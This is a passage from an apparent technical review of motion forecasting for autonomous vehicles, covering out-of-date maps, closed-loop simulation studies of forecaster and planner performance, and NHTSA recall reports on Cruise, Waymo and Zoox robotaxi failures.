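The severity levels are artificial, and some are extreme. The hardest camera failure setting switches off five of the six cameras, after which a real vehicle should probably stop. The averages therefore do not represent performance on a typical snowy day. MapBench also scores maps rather than forecasts, and Gu and colleagues' results show that a better map score does not always come with a better forecast. Real snow would degrade tracking as well as mapping, so a forecaster would receive both a worse map and worse tracks.

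### When the prepared map is out of date

Snow on the lens does not affect a prepared map, but the map can be wrong even when the sensors are working properly. If a road crew repaints two lanes as one, the map will still show two until it is updated. A forecaster that relies on the map may predict that a car will continue in a lane that no longer exists.

Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, assembled a public dataset of road changes that make a car's map out of date, recorded by a self-driving fleet in the six cities of Argoverse 2. It contains 1,043 recordings with an average length of 54 seconds, and more than 200 of them include a real difference between the road and the onboard map. By their count, nuScenes, the first Argoverse dataset and the Waymo sensor recordings contain no such differences. Recordings in which the map always matches the road give a forecaster no examples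 from which to learn when to rely less on the map.

The labels cover permanent changes to lane geometry and crosswalks. Of the positions sampled every five metres of driving, about 3,800 had a change nearby. Only lane geometry had changed at 83% of these, only crosswalks at 12%, and both at 5%. These shares reflect how far each change extends along the road as well as how common it is, since new lane markings may run for a whole block.

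To estimate how often changes occur, Lambert and Hays divided the cities into 30-by-30-metre squares and counted those that changed within five months, using only squares the fleet had visited at least five times.

| City | Changed squares per 1,000 in five months |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 |
| Detroit | 5.6 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 |
| Miami | 3.8 |
| Austin | 0.9 |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 |

If changes occurred at a steady rate, about 1.6% of Pittsburgh's squares would change in a year, roughly ten times the share in Palo Alto. These figures cover city streets, not motorways. Lambert and Hays estimate that a square on a vehicle's route has about a 5.5 in 100,000 chance of having changed. If each square corresponds to 30 metres of driving, a car would encounter a changed square about every 540 kilometres. Changes this rare have almost no effect on an average error, but a fleet that drives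 a million kilometres would encounter about 1,800 changed squares.

Many of these encounters would be harmless, because a missing crosswalk matters little if nobody is crossing. The dataset gives the frequency of map changes, not of forecast errors. Lambert and Hays used it to train programs that detect when the map and the sensor data disagree. Real changes were so scarce that they trained the programs on maps they had altered themselves. The programs also detected real changes, but performed considerably worse on them.

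### Roadworks and temporary lanes

Lambert and Hays left out temporary changes such as roadworks and closed lanes, which they note are far more common in cities than permanent ones. The figure of one changed square per 540 kilometres therefore understates how often the map is wrong. They argue that the car should handle temporary changes by detecting cones and barriers as objects, and point out that nuScenes labels both.

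A car may detect a row of cones across a lane and still forecast as if the lane were open, because the forecaster's input may contain only the prepared map and the tracks of road users. The forecaster could instead infer the closure from the cars ahead as they merge. Other road users' movements are therefore more useful for forecasting in roadworks than on an ordinary street, and a forecaster that has learned to rely mainly on the map may react late.

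Scene attack, SafeShift, LongComp and ControlledShifts do not isolate this situation. Scene attack always gives the forecaster the correct map of the bent road, and the other three do not check whether the map was current. These four therefore cannot show how a forecaster performs in roadworks, though a benchmark for that may exist elsewhere.

Researchers could use the *Trust, but Verify* recordings to test forecasting after permanent road changes, since the recordings contain the sensor data and the outdated map that the car was using. They would need to extract the tracks of other vehicles and draw a corrected map for each place. They could then run the same forecaster on the same traffic with the old map, the corrected map and no map. The old map would contain realistic errors, and the recorded drivers would be following the new markings.

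## Whether forecast errors lead to bad driving in simulation

A higher error on a forecasting benchmark matters to passengers only if it changes how the vehicle drives, and often it doesn't. The metric minADE gives a one-metre error about a car parked in a side street the same weight as a one-metre error about a car merging from a slip road. No sensible plan depends on the first error, but the second can determine whether the forecast puts the merging car in the ego vehicle's lane, and so whether the planner brakes.

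The ego vehicle's response also changes what the forecaster has to predict. The merging driver will probably go first if the ego vehicle slows down, but may wait if it keeps its speed. A recording shows only what happened after one of these choices. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) call the resulting difference between recordings and real driving the dynamics gap, and try to measure its effect.

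### Eight forecasters with two planners

Tran and colleagues tested eight forecasters, ranging from a constant-velocity rule to LaneGCN, by using them to drive a vehicle in SUMMIT, a simulator with real road maps and dense traffic. The learned forecasters were trained on recordings from the same simulator, so the experiment did not test how they handle a shift in conditions. Each forecaster provided predictions to two planners in 50 scenarios. RVO, the simpler planner, treats a forecast as certain, while DESPOT accounts for uncertainty and for other agents' reactions. The driving score averaged safety (how rarely the ego vehicle came within a metre of another agent), speed and smoothness.

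Average error on recordings had no significant correlation with the driving score. With DESPOT, driving tended to be better when the forecaster had larger errors, though with eight forecasters that could be chance. When the researchers measured error during the simulated drives instead, it correlated much more strongly with the driving score. The table shows how much each change to the error measure shifted its correlation with the driving score in the expected direction.

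| Change | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Measure errors while driving | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Score the best of several paths | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Count only agents that may affect the plan | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Include partly hidden agents | −0.22 | 0.16 |
| Total disparity | 1.00 | 1.65 |

The total is apparently the distance from the original correlation to a perfect −1. If so, the original correlations were about 0 for RVO and +0.65 for DESPOT, and measuring forecast errors during driving changed them to −0.77 and −0.51.

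Tran and colleagues conclude that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the disparity with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT. The changes in each column add up to more than the total, so these percentages are not shares of a whole. Cause and effect could also run both ways, since a vehicle that drives jerkily may make its neighbours harder to predict and so raise the forecast error in the same runs. Anyone with a simulator to measure this error can also use it to measure the driving directly.

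Computing time mattered too, because a forecast has to arrive in time for the planner to use it. When DESPOT had to run in real time, the constant-velocity rule (1 millisecond) scored 0.753 and LaneGCN (24 milliseconds) scored 0.637. With 30 times as long to plan, they scored 0.761 and 0.742. Faster hardware has presumably narrowed the real-time gap since 2023.

### Collisions with perfect forecasts

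To find out whether the planner or the forecaster is at fault, researchers can replace the forecasts with what the other agents really did next. Then

loss due to the planner = 1 − score with perfect forecasts

loss due to the forecaster = score with perfect forecasts − score with the forecaster

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Closing the Loop*, using nuPlan's simulator and 50 scenes in which the ego vehicle and another agent would reach the same point at nearly the same time. The other agents replayed their recorded motion. One planner, MPCC, uses only the most probable predicted path of each agent, while the other, RBMPCC, prepares separate plans for different predicted paths and delays choosing between them. The forecasting models had been trained on four other datasets, so nuPlan was new to them.

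| Forecaster | minFDE while driving | MPCC: score, collisions | RBMPCC: score, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 m | 0.746, 12% | 0.881, 2% |
| MTR | 2.20 m | 0.697, 12% | 0.818, 8% |
| MTR with 86% fewer parameters | 2.31 m | 0.697, 16% | 0.850, 2% |
| Wayformer | 1.95 m | 0.654, 14% | 0.837, 6% |
| AutoBot | 2.47 m | 0.585, 14% | 0.790, 8% |
| Simple motion rules, one path / six paths | 8.22 / 4.00 m | 0.697, 18% | 0.748, 4% |

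With MTR's forecasts, planning accounted for 0.254 of the points MPCC lost and forecasting for only 0.049. For RBMPCC, planning accounted for 0.119 and forecasting for 0.063. Switching from MPCC to RBMPCC with MTR's forecasts raised the score by 0.121 points, more than perfect forecasts would have raised it with either planner. Some of the loss attributed to planning may come from the simulation, because replayed cars do not make room for the self-driving car.

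The small MTR's driving score was at least as high as the full one's. The collision rates are too coarse to rank them, because 2% of 50 scenes is one scene and 8% is four. AutoBot scored low with MPCC, probably because its forecasts changed about twice as much from one moment to the next as MTR's, so MPCC had to keep replanning around a different most probable path. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between the consistency of successive forecasts and driving, so its importance may depend on the planner.

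MTR's minFDE was 1.31 metres on held-out scenarios from its training datasets, 1.43 on nuPlan generally and 2.20 in the interactive scenes, where accurate forecasts mattered most. Even so, Bouzidi and colleagues found that driving with RBMPCC stayed robust until the average error in a simulation reached about 1.3 metres. A rise of a few tenths of a metre under shift, like many of those in ControlledShifts, could therefore leave the driving unchanged. That depends on how the error is distributed, because the same average rise could come from a few badly predicted merges.

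### Where accuracy and driving improve together

There is also evidence that better forecasts lead to better driving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, trained forecasting models of the same design at many sizes, then briefly retrained each to plan the ego vehicle's path. Models trained with more computation had lower open-loop errors and failed fewer simulations. The report suggests that earlier studies missed this link because they compared models that differed in design, size and training objective.

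This explanation is reasonable, and it means a company enlarging a single design can learn something from its open-loop scores. But the report counted a simulation as failed if the vehicle collided, made much more progress than the human driver, or made much less. The last two conditions measure imitation, as open-loop error does, so some agreement between the open-loop scores and the simulation results is unsurprising.

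Displacement error remains a poor guide to how well different designs drive in simulation. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that accuracy in forecasting the ego vehicle's recorded path came partly at the expense of closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a preprint by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), compared published results for seven planners and reported a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score. The correlation recalculated from the scores listed in the preprint is −0.14. With so few planners, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

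Another open-loop score, from the planning benchmark NAVSIM, tracked closed-loop driving much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. It rates a planned path on collisions, staying on the road, near misses, progress and comfort. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 and the collision check only 0.45, partly because nearly every planner passed that check about 98% of the time. SafeDrive had the best collision result but dropped from third place to fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. These scores apply to the ego vehicle's planned path, so they cannot directly replace minADE for forecasts of other agents.

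### Weighting forecasts by how critical the scene is

Planning-aware evaluation is meant to score forecasts by how much their errors affect planning. Some earlier methods, which Tran and colleagues review, give more weight to agents that the ego vehicle reacts to more strongly, so an error about a merging car counts more than one about a parked car. These methods still use recordings, so they do not remove the dynamics gap.

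Da, Isele and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, presented at the AAAI conference, propose that accuracy should count most on a quiet motorway, and variety among the predicted paths at a busy junction, where the planner needs warning of everything a neighbour might do. Their score is

score = P · diversity + (1 − P) · (−ADE)

where P is the probability that the scene is critical. A network estimates P from the recent motion of the ego vehicle and its neighbours. Diversity measures the area over which the predicted paths spread.

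They tested the score on 9,059 nuScenes scenarios with one planner and calculated its correlation with driving performance separately for each forecaster.

| Evaluation score | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (−ADE) | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| Diversity alone | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| Combined score | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

Only the combined score's correlation with driving has the right sign for all three forecasters. But a correlation of 0.27 explains about 7% of the variation in driving, and one of 0.18 about 3%. Each column covers a single forecaster, so the correlations compare scenes with one another. Da and colleagues want to use the score to choose the forecaster that drives best, and these correlations do not test that use. Comparing scenes may also explain why larger errors went with better driving, because on a fast, open road errors in metres grow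 and the vehicle makes good progress.

Another weakness of the formula is that a forecaster could raise its score in critical scenes by scattering its paths, including to places no car would go. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to places a vehicle can physically reach. This would help, but a car can reach many places where nobody would drive it.

### CARNOVEL's unfamiliar roads

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) tested driving under distribution shift directly, using their CARNOVEL benchmark in the CARLA simulator. Planners learn by imitating CARLA's autopilot in one town, then drive in situations missing from that town, including roundabouts, hills and turns that are not right angles.

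They also proposed a planner for such situations, robust imitative planning (RIP). It trains several copies of a model that estimates how likely the expert would be to drive a given path y in a scene x. It then chooses

y* = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y | x)

where q_k is the estimate of copy k, with an added term that draws the path towards the destination. The planner thus judges each path by the copy that rates it lowest. Suppose three copies give a sharp turn log-likelihoods of −1, −2 and −9, and a gentler one −4, −4 and −5. The sharp turn has the better average, −4 against −4.3, but RIP picks the gentler turn because its worst rating is −5, not −9. A second version of RIP uses the average.

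The table gives the percentage of drives that reached the destination without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating, camera input | 0 | 50 | 8 | 20 |
| Its teacher, exact simulator state | 3 | 5 | 0 | 65 |
| Deep Imitative Model, one copy | 74 | 70 | 20 | 47 |
| RIP, average of copies | 84 | 97.5 | 38 | 65 |
| RIP, worst copy | 87 | 87.5 | 42 | 63 |

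Learning by Cheating and the Deep Imitative Model had both scored close to 100% on the standard CARLA test, where models are also trained in one town and tested in another, so the second town evidently contained little that was new.

Poor perception cannot explain most of the failures on unusual roads, since the teacher planner received the exact state of the simulation and still failed on every roundabout. In the busy town, the teacher did far better than the camera version, so perception probably mattered there. RIP doubled the success rate on roundabouts but failed on more than half of them.

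Disagreement between RIP's copies gave useful warning of a crash four seconds ahead, but a single model's own likelihood did not. At city speeds, four seconds is long enough to stop, while the one second of warning from the gradient-based detector described earlier is not. In another experiment, the autopilot supplied a demonstration whenever the copies disagreed too much, and the planner learned from it. Success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations, so unfamiliarity must have caused some of the failures. Filos and colleagues warn that a planner updated this way may forget what it learned before.

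These planners date from 2020 and imitate an expert's path without separately forecasting other agents. The results show that unfamiliar road shapes can cause driving failures, but they are weak evidence about current systems.

### Shift & Drift: new cities recorded from the air

*Shift & Drift*, a July 2026 preprint by Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, repeats the exercise with recent planners. The researchers ran five planners developed for nuPlan, whose recordings come from US cities and Singapore, in 1,182 scenarios from San Francisco and four German cities, without further training. Drones had recorded the traffic, so the researchers picked a car in each recording as the ego vehicle and converted the maps to nuPlan's format. The new scenarios contain many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's.

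Scores run from 0 to 100. In the "replayed" columns, the other agents repeat their recorded motion. In the "reactive" column, a simple driver model controls the other vehicles.

| Planner | nuPlan, replayed | New places, replayed | New places, reactive | No at-fault collision, new places, replayed | Progress relative to human, new places, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 89% | 50% |
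| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 49.4 | 86% | 36% |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.0 | 89% | 39% |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49.4 | 79% | 49% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 70.3 | 89% | 83% |
| Recorded human driver | 96.4 | 90.7 | 71.6 | 100% | 99% |

The five planners scored within ten points of each other on nuPlan, but the best and worst were 39 points apart in the new places with replayed traffic. The researchers relaxed several scoring limits for the new places. For example, they let the vehicle go up to 3 metres outside the drivable area instead of 0.3. The planners' scores might have dropped further under the original limits, which would have given the human drivers only about 65.

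Canevaro and colleagues conclude that imitation planners tend to fail dangerously and rule-based ones cautiously. Diffusion Planner fits this pattern, but PLUTO avoided collisions about as often as PDM-Closed. PLUTO and PlanTF mostly failed by not moving. In nearly half the scenarios, they made less than a fifth of the human driver's progress. CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed also comes from progress, since the two avoided at-fault collisions equally often. CaRL is the only planner in the test that learned by trial and error, and its reward was closely related to the benchmark's score, which probably helped it.

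The San Francisco results give a rough idea of how much of the loss is due to German streets. CaRL scored 7 points below its nuPlan result there and PDM-Closed 15 points below, while the three planners that use imitation scored between 33 and 53 points below theirs. Those three did poorly even in an American city, either because its traffic was new to them or because the recordings came from drones instead of cars.

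The benchmark does not separate forecasting failures from planning failures, though some of its examples suggest one or the other. All the planners had trouble predicting the movement of a bus, which looks like a forecasting problem. Most also did not use the opposite lane to pass parked vehicles, which requires no forecast of the parked vehicles. Giving perfect forecasts to the planners that use forecasts, as Bouzidi and colleagues did, would help show how common each kind of failure is.

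### Disturbing the vehicle's motion

The second part of *Shift & Drift* adds errors to the ego vehicle's acceleration and steering. One kind is independent at every step, like a jitter. The other persists for about half a second, like a gust of crosswind, and follows

x(next) = x − θ x Δt + σ √Δt ε

where x is the current error, Δt the time step, ε a random number, σ the strength and θ = 2 per second the rate at which the error fades.

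At the highest strength, persistent errors reduced the nuPlan scores to 87.1 for CaRL, 70.5 for PDM-Closed, 63.4 for PLUTO, 52.9 for Diffusion Planner and 42.7 for PlanTF. Independent errors did less harm to every planner, even though the formula makes them about twice as large at a typical moment for the same σ. The damage therefore comes from the errors' persistence. In one run, Diffusion Planner drifted from its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic. Scoring a forecaster on a single recorded moment does not test how it performs after its own earlier mistakes have changed the situation.

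In Canevaro and colleagues' tests, persistent errors lowered all five planners' scores by a smaller percentage in the new places than on nuPlan. PlanTF, for example, lost 32% in the new places and 49% on nuPlan. This may be because a vehicle that is already standing still has little room to drift. The results are evidence against the researchers' suggestion that disturbances compound the difficulty of new places.

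### What simulated traffic leaves out

Simulation can repeat a dangerous scene exactly, let small errors build up and account for the delay caused by the forecaster's computing time. The behaviour of other road users is much harder to simulate realistically.

Replayed agents move realistically because their movements were recorded from real people, but they do not react to the ego vehicle. If it brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind may drive into it. Canevaro and colleagues point out that recordings made from a car also miss agents hidden from that car, so a simulated vehicle that takes a different path can drive through someone who was really there. Drone recordings largely avoid missing agents in this way.

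Reactive traffic also introduces errors. When the driver model controlled the other vehicles in the new places, the recorded human's score fell from 90.7 to 71.6, and the human became responsible for a collision in 22% of scenarios. The human had driven safely among the real drivers, but the simulated ones behaved differently. The same change raised PLUTO's score by 26 points and moved it from fourth to second among the planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) adds that nuPlan's driver model resembles the one inside some rule-based planners, which may give those planners an unfair advantage.

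Replay is still useful for telling planner failures from forecaster failures. The cleanest way to do this is to give the planner a perfect forecast, which exists only when the other agents' future is fixed and they do not react to the vehicle.

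## Failures of deployed vehicles on public roads

Researchers can rerun a simulated crash with perfect forecasts to find out whether the forecaster caused it, but outsiders cannot do this for a crash on a public road. The most detailed public evidence comes from reports that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, when they recall vehicles or software. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update to cars the company owns, which it has often installed before filing the report. In a few of these reports, companies attribute the fault to a wrong prediction of what another road user would do. Others involve the map.

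### A bus that bends and a pickup towed at an angle

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

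The rear section was in view the whole time, so a simpler forecaster that only extrapolated the section's measured motion might have braked earlier. A software release on 12 January 2023 introduced the fault. Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash and reported that the same situation would no longer cause a collision, but did not explain what it had changed.

A perturbation test could look for this fault by hiding the front section's track in recordings of a braking bus and checking whether the model still predicts that the rear section will slow down. The data would have to link the two sections. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset gives each agent a single heading, which cannot describe a bus bent at its joint. Its offboard labels may also fill in positions that a car on the road would not have. Public recordings may well include articulated buses, but none of the robustness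 tests described earlier examines them separately.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had a related failure in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck driving straight along a shared turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup hung at an angle, partly in the next lane, where a Waymo car approaching from behind hit it. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

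In a public statement, Waymo (2024) blamed the wrong prediction on a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. The company did not say where the software had predicted the pickup would go. Vehicles normally travel in the direction they point or follow directly behind whatever is towing them. The pickup did neither, so the software may have predicted that it would move out of the way. The repeat collision suggests a systematic error, which every car with the same software would share. Waymo updated its 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January.

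Researchers could test for this by rotating a vehicle's recorded heading without changing its path. The correct forecast would stay the same, which avoids the usual difficulty with edited scenes. Zhang and colleagues shift a vehicle's positions but don't change its heading relative to its path. Re-splitting the data by how unusual the tracks are might also miss the pickup, because it followed an ordinary straight path.

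### A pole without a road edge on the map

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. The Robot Report gives its speed as 8 mph. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together could cause such a collision. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception system gave it a low damage score. It was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have steered around.

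Waymo's new software improved the response to poles, and its new map added the missing kind of road edge. By 6 June, all 672 affected vehicles had both.

The crash shows that a single omission on a prepared map can contribute to a collision when another part of the system also makes a mistake. It was not a forecasting failure, because a pole does not move. The map-removal experiments described earlier would miss the problem because they score the predicted paths of moving agents. Datasets of map changes might not include it either, because Waymo reports a missing edge, not a road that had changed since the survey. Deleting road edges near fixed objects in a closed-loop simulation could reveal the problem.

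A recall over flooded roads also involved the map. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as an interim remedy. Waymo did not name the map as a cause. Testing for this kind of failure would require a simulated road that becomes impassable while the map still shows it as open. None of the forecasting benchmarks described earlier includes such a road.

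### Collisions after a confident wrong forecast

Cruise's earlier recall followed a collision with a driver who broke traffic rules. On 3 June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), an oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph, above the 25 mph limit, in a lane for buses and right turns. The Cruise software predicted that this car would turn right into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the junction to avoid a frontal crash. But the other driver left the turn lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

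The lane suggested a right turn, but the speed made one unlikely. With the friction limit used in scene attack, a car at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) needs a turning radius of at least

R = v² / (μg) = 17.9² / (0.7 × 9.81) = 47 m

which is much wider than most right turns at city junctions. The driver could still have slowed down first, so a right turn wasn't impossible, but a forecaster should have given considerable weight to the car going straight on.

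Cruise temporarily stopped its cars from making such left turns and reduced its service area. On 6 July it released software with better predictions and said the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. Police put most of the blame on the other driver in their report.

A suitable re-split would reserve for testing the vehicles that go straight from a turn-only lane. Recordings with lane maps could supply such cases, but the re-splits described earlier do not isolate them. A forecaster restricted to legal routes, such as Abouelazm and colleagues' boundary method, could do particularly badly on this test.

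An empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, again without injuries. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes how this can happen when a car creeps out of a driveway and then stops. The robotaxi may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into its lane. It then plans its path around that movement and cannot respond in time when the car remains stopped.

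Zoox paused all driverless operations and found in simulation that the fault occurred only above 40 mph. It resumed service on slower roads two days after the crash and updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April.

minADE could easily miss this fault because it ignores probabilities. Brier-FDE and Waymo's contest score take them into account, so suitable measures already exist. They would be more useful here if researchers reported them separately for cars emerging from driveways. A risk-based test set such as SafeShift may include some of these scenes, because a creeping car would enter the lane if it carried on.

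An earlier Zoox recall covered braking for collisions that would not have happened. Zoox (2025) reports two such crashes in April 2024. In the first, a test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later, a motorcycle riding between lanes approached another Zoox vehicle quickly and crossed behind it from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle.

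NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Existing recordings could reveal part of this problem, since they contain many cyclists and motorcyclists who pass close to the ego vehicle without touching it. A test could count how often the most probable forecast wrongly predicts that they will hit the vehicle. The usual collision rate does not separate these false alarms from other predicted collisions. Finding out which false alarms lead to a rear-end crash would require a simulation with following traffic.

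### A forecasting update and stopped school buses

Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 shows how a forecasting change can cause errors elsewhere in the system. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other agents' intentions. Afterwards, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

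Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from its vehicles passing stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin had documented 19 illegal passes, one while a student was still in the road. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated 3,067 vehicles so that staying still for a school bus took priority over clearing the way. As Waymo describes it, the update changed the car's priorities but not the new prediction method. That method may have been more accurate on average and still have triggered the older feature at the wrong moments.

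An open-loop benchmark would not reveal this fault because the fault depended on how the rest of the system used the forecast. To find it, Waymo would have needed to run the old and new forecasters with the same planner in simulated encounters with school buses. A public version of this test would need to record the state of the stop arm, as current datasets do for traffic lights. None of the closed-loop studies described earlier covers this case.

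The remedy may not have been sufficient. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing it because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo completed the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The later incidents may have other causes, because NHTSA had asked Waymo about any passing of a school bus that was loading, unloading or preparing to do either, which covers more than the fault in the recall.

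### Roadworks and police hand signals

Waymo has had more trouble with roadworks, but the evidence does not show that forecasting was at fault. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases from April and May 2026 in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and it mentions neither forecasts nor an error in the map. The problem continued after the update. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. The CBS article also mentions robotaxis that shut down during a power cut in San Francisco, again without linking this to forecasting.

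A recall over police hand signals is more relevant here because it concerns unusual traffic control and a person who was temporarily hidden. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) describes a collision after a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions and then had its view of the officer blocked. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a less reliable second-hand account of the filing, adds that the officer had signalled the car to stop. It says the car moved forward once cross-traffic hid the officer, and hit a vehicle coming from behind a large obstruction.

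If that account is right, Waymo's software stopped acting on an instruction too soon. That would be roughly the opposite of the error in Cruise's bus crash, where the software relied too long on an assumption about something it could no longer detect. The CausalAgents deletions do not test for Waymo's error, but a closed-loop test could, by hiding the officer for a few seconds and checking that the car stays where it is.

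Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November 2026. Several months earlier, NHTSA had called on autonomous vehicle companies to improve how their cars respond in emergencies, according to *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026).

### Few collisions and incomplete explanations

Most of the recalls are based on very few known collisions. The dates in the table are those the companies gave for the affected software or map.

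| Recall | Vehicles | Affected versions | Known collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | 80 | May to July 2022 | 1 |
| Cruise, articulated bus | 300 | January to March 2023 | 1 |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | March 2022 to December 2023 | 2 |
| Waymo, utility pole | 672 | March 2022 to June 2024 | 1 |
| Zoox, car in driveway | 270 | August 2024 to April 2025 | 1 |
| Waymo, school buses | 3,067 | August to November 2025 | 0 |

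If the towed-pickup fault was present from the start, it existed for 21 months before it led to a known collision. Other faults could also remain unnoticed until a car meets the combination of circumstances that triggers them.

The companies also investigate and explain their own failures. They have an interest in describing a fault as rare and already fixed, and outsiders cannot check the explanation without the recorded forecasts. None of these filings gives the predicted paths or their probabilities. In Waymo's reports on the pickup and the pole, the cause field contains only "NR" ("not reported"), although other fields describe the fault.

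Discussions with the regulator can affect whether a failure becomes a recall. Cruise filed its left-turn report after NHTSA suggested it. Zoox first argued that its hard braking was not a defect, because such situations were unlikely and the crashes were minor, but later agreed to file. The number of forecasting recalls is therefore a poor measure of how often forecasts fail, and using it to compare companies would be misleading.

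Only Cruise's left-turn report includes a count of comparable maneuvers, with one incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. Because the rate is based on a single event, it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 5 million. It also excludes turns in which the forecast was wrong but no incident followed, so it does not measure the forecaster's error rate.

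### Why fleet crash rates cannot isolate the forecaster

Waymo's overall crash figures are much more favourable than these failures might suggest. In November 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reported the company's claims of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human-driven vehicles. A year earlier, NPR reported Waymo's figure of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and said two independent analyses supported the claim that its cars were safer than human drivers. These are good reasons to think the whole system avoids many crashes, but they are little help in judging how accurate its forecasts are.

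A crash rate combines several quantities:

crashes per mile = e · w · h + c

Here e is the number of encounters per mile in which the forecast matters, w is the share of those forecasts that are wrong, h is the share of wrong forecasts that end in a crash, and c is the rate of crashes with other causes. Two fleets can have the same rate of forecast-related crashes even if one fleet's forecasts are wrong twice as often. Suppose both have one relevant encounter per mile. In the first fleet, one forecast in 1,000 is wrong, and one wrong forecast in 1,000 leads to a crash. In the second, two forecasts in 1,000 are wrong, but the planner keeps a larger distance, so only one wrong forecast in 2,000 leads to a crash. Both fleets have one forecast-related crash per million miles.

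The other terms vary too. A company can reduce e by avoiding difficult junctions, as Cruise did when it suspended left turns. The term c includes perception faults and crashes caused entirely by other drivers. When a company compares its vehicles with human drivers, the percentage also depends on which human crashes and roads it uses as the baseline.

Crash rates may reflect few of these failures, as the school-bus fault shows. Waymo's fleet drives 2 million miles a week, according to an NHTSA figure cited by NPR. At that rate, the cars drove roughly 15 million miles between the wide release of the new prediction method in mid-September 2025 and the start of the fix in early November. Cars were driving past stopped school buses, but Waymo reported no collisions from the fault, so it added nothing to the crash rate.

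Crash rates also combine many software versions. Cruise's bus fault lasted about ten weeks, and Waymo's school-bus fault began with one release and, according to Waymo, ended with another. A multi-year average can improve even when the latest forecaster handles some situations worse than the previous one did. To measure the forecaster separately, companies would need to publish how often its most probable forecasts were wrong for each software version and type of encounter, including harmless errors.
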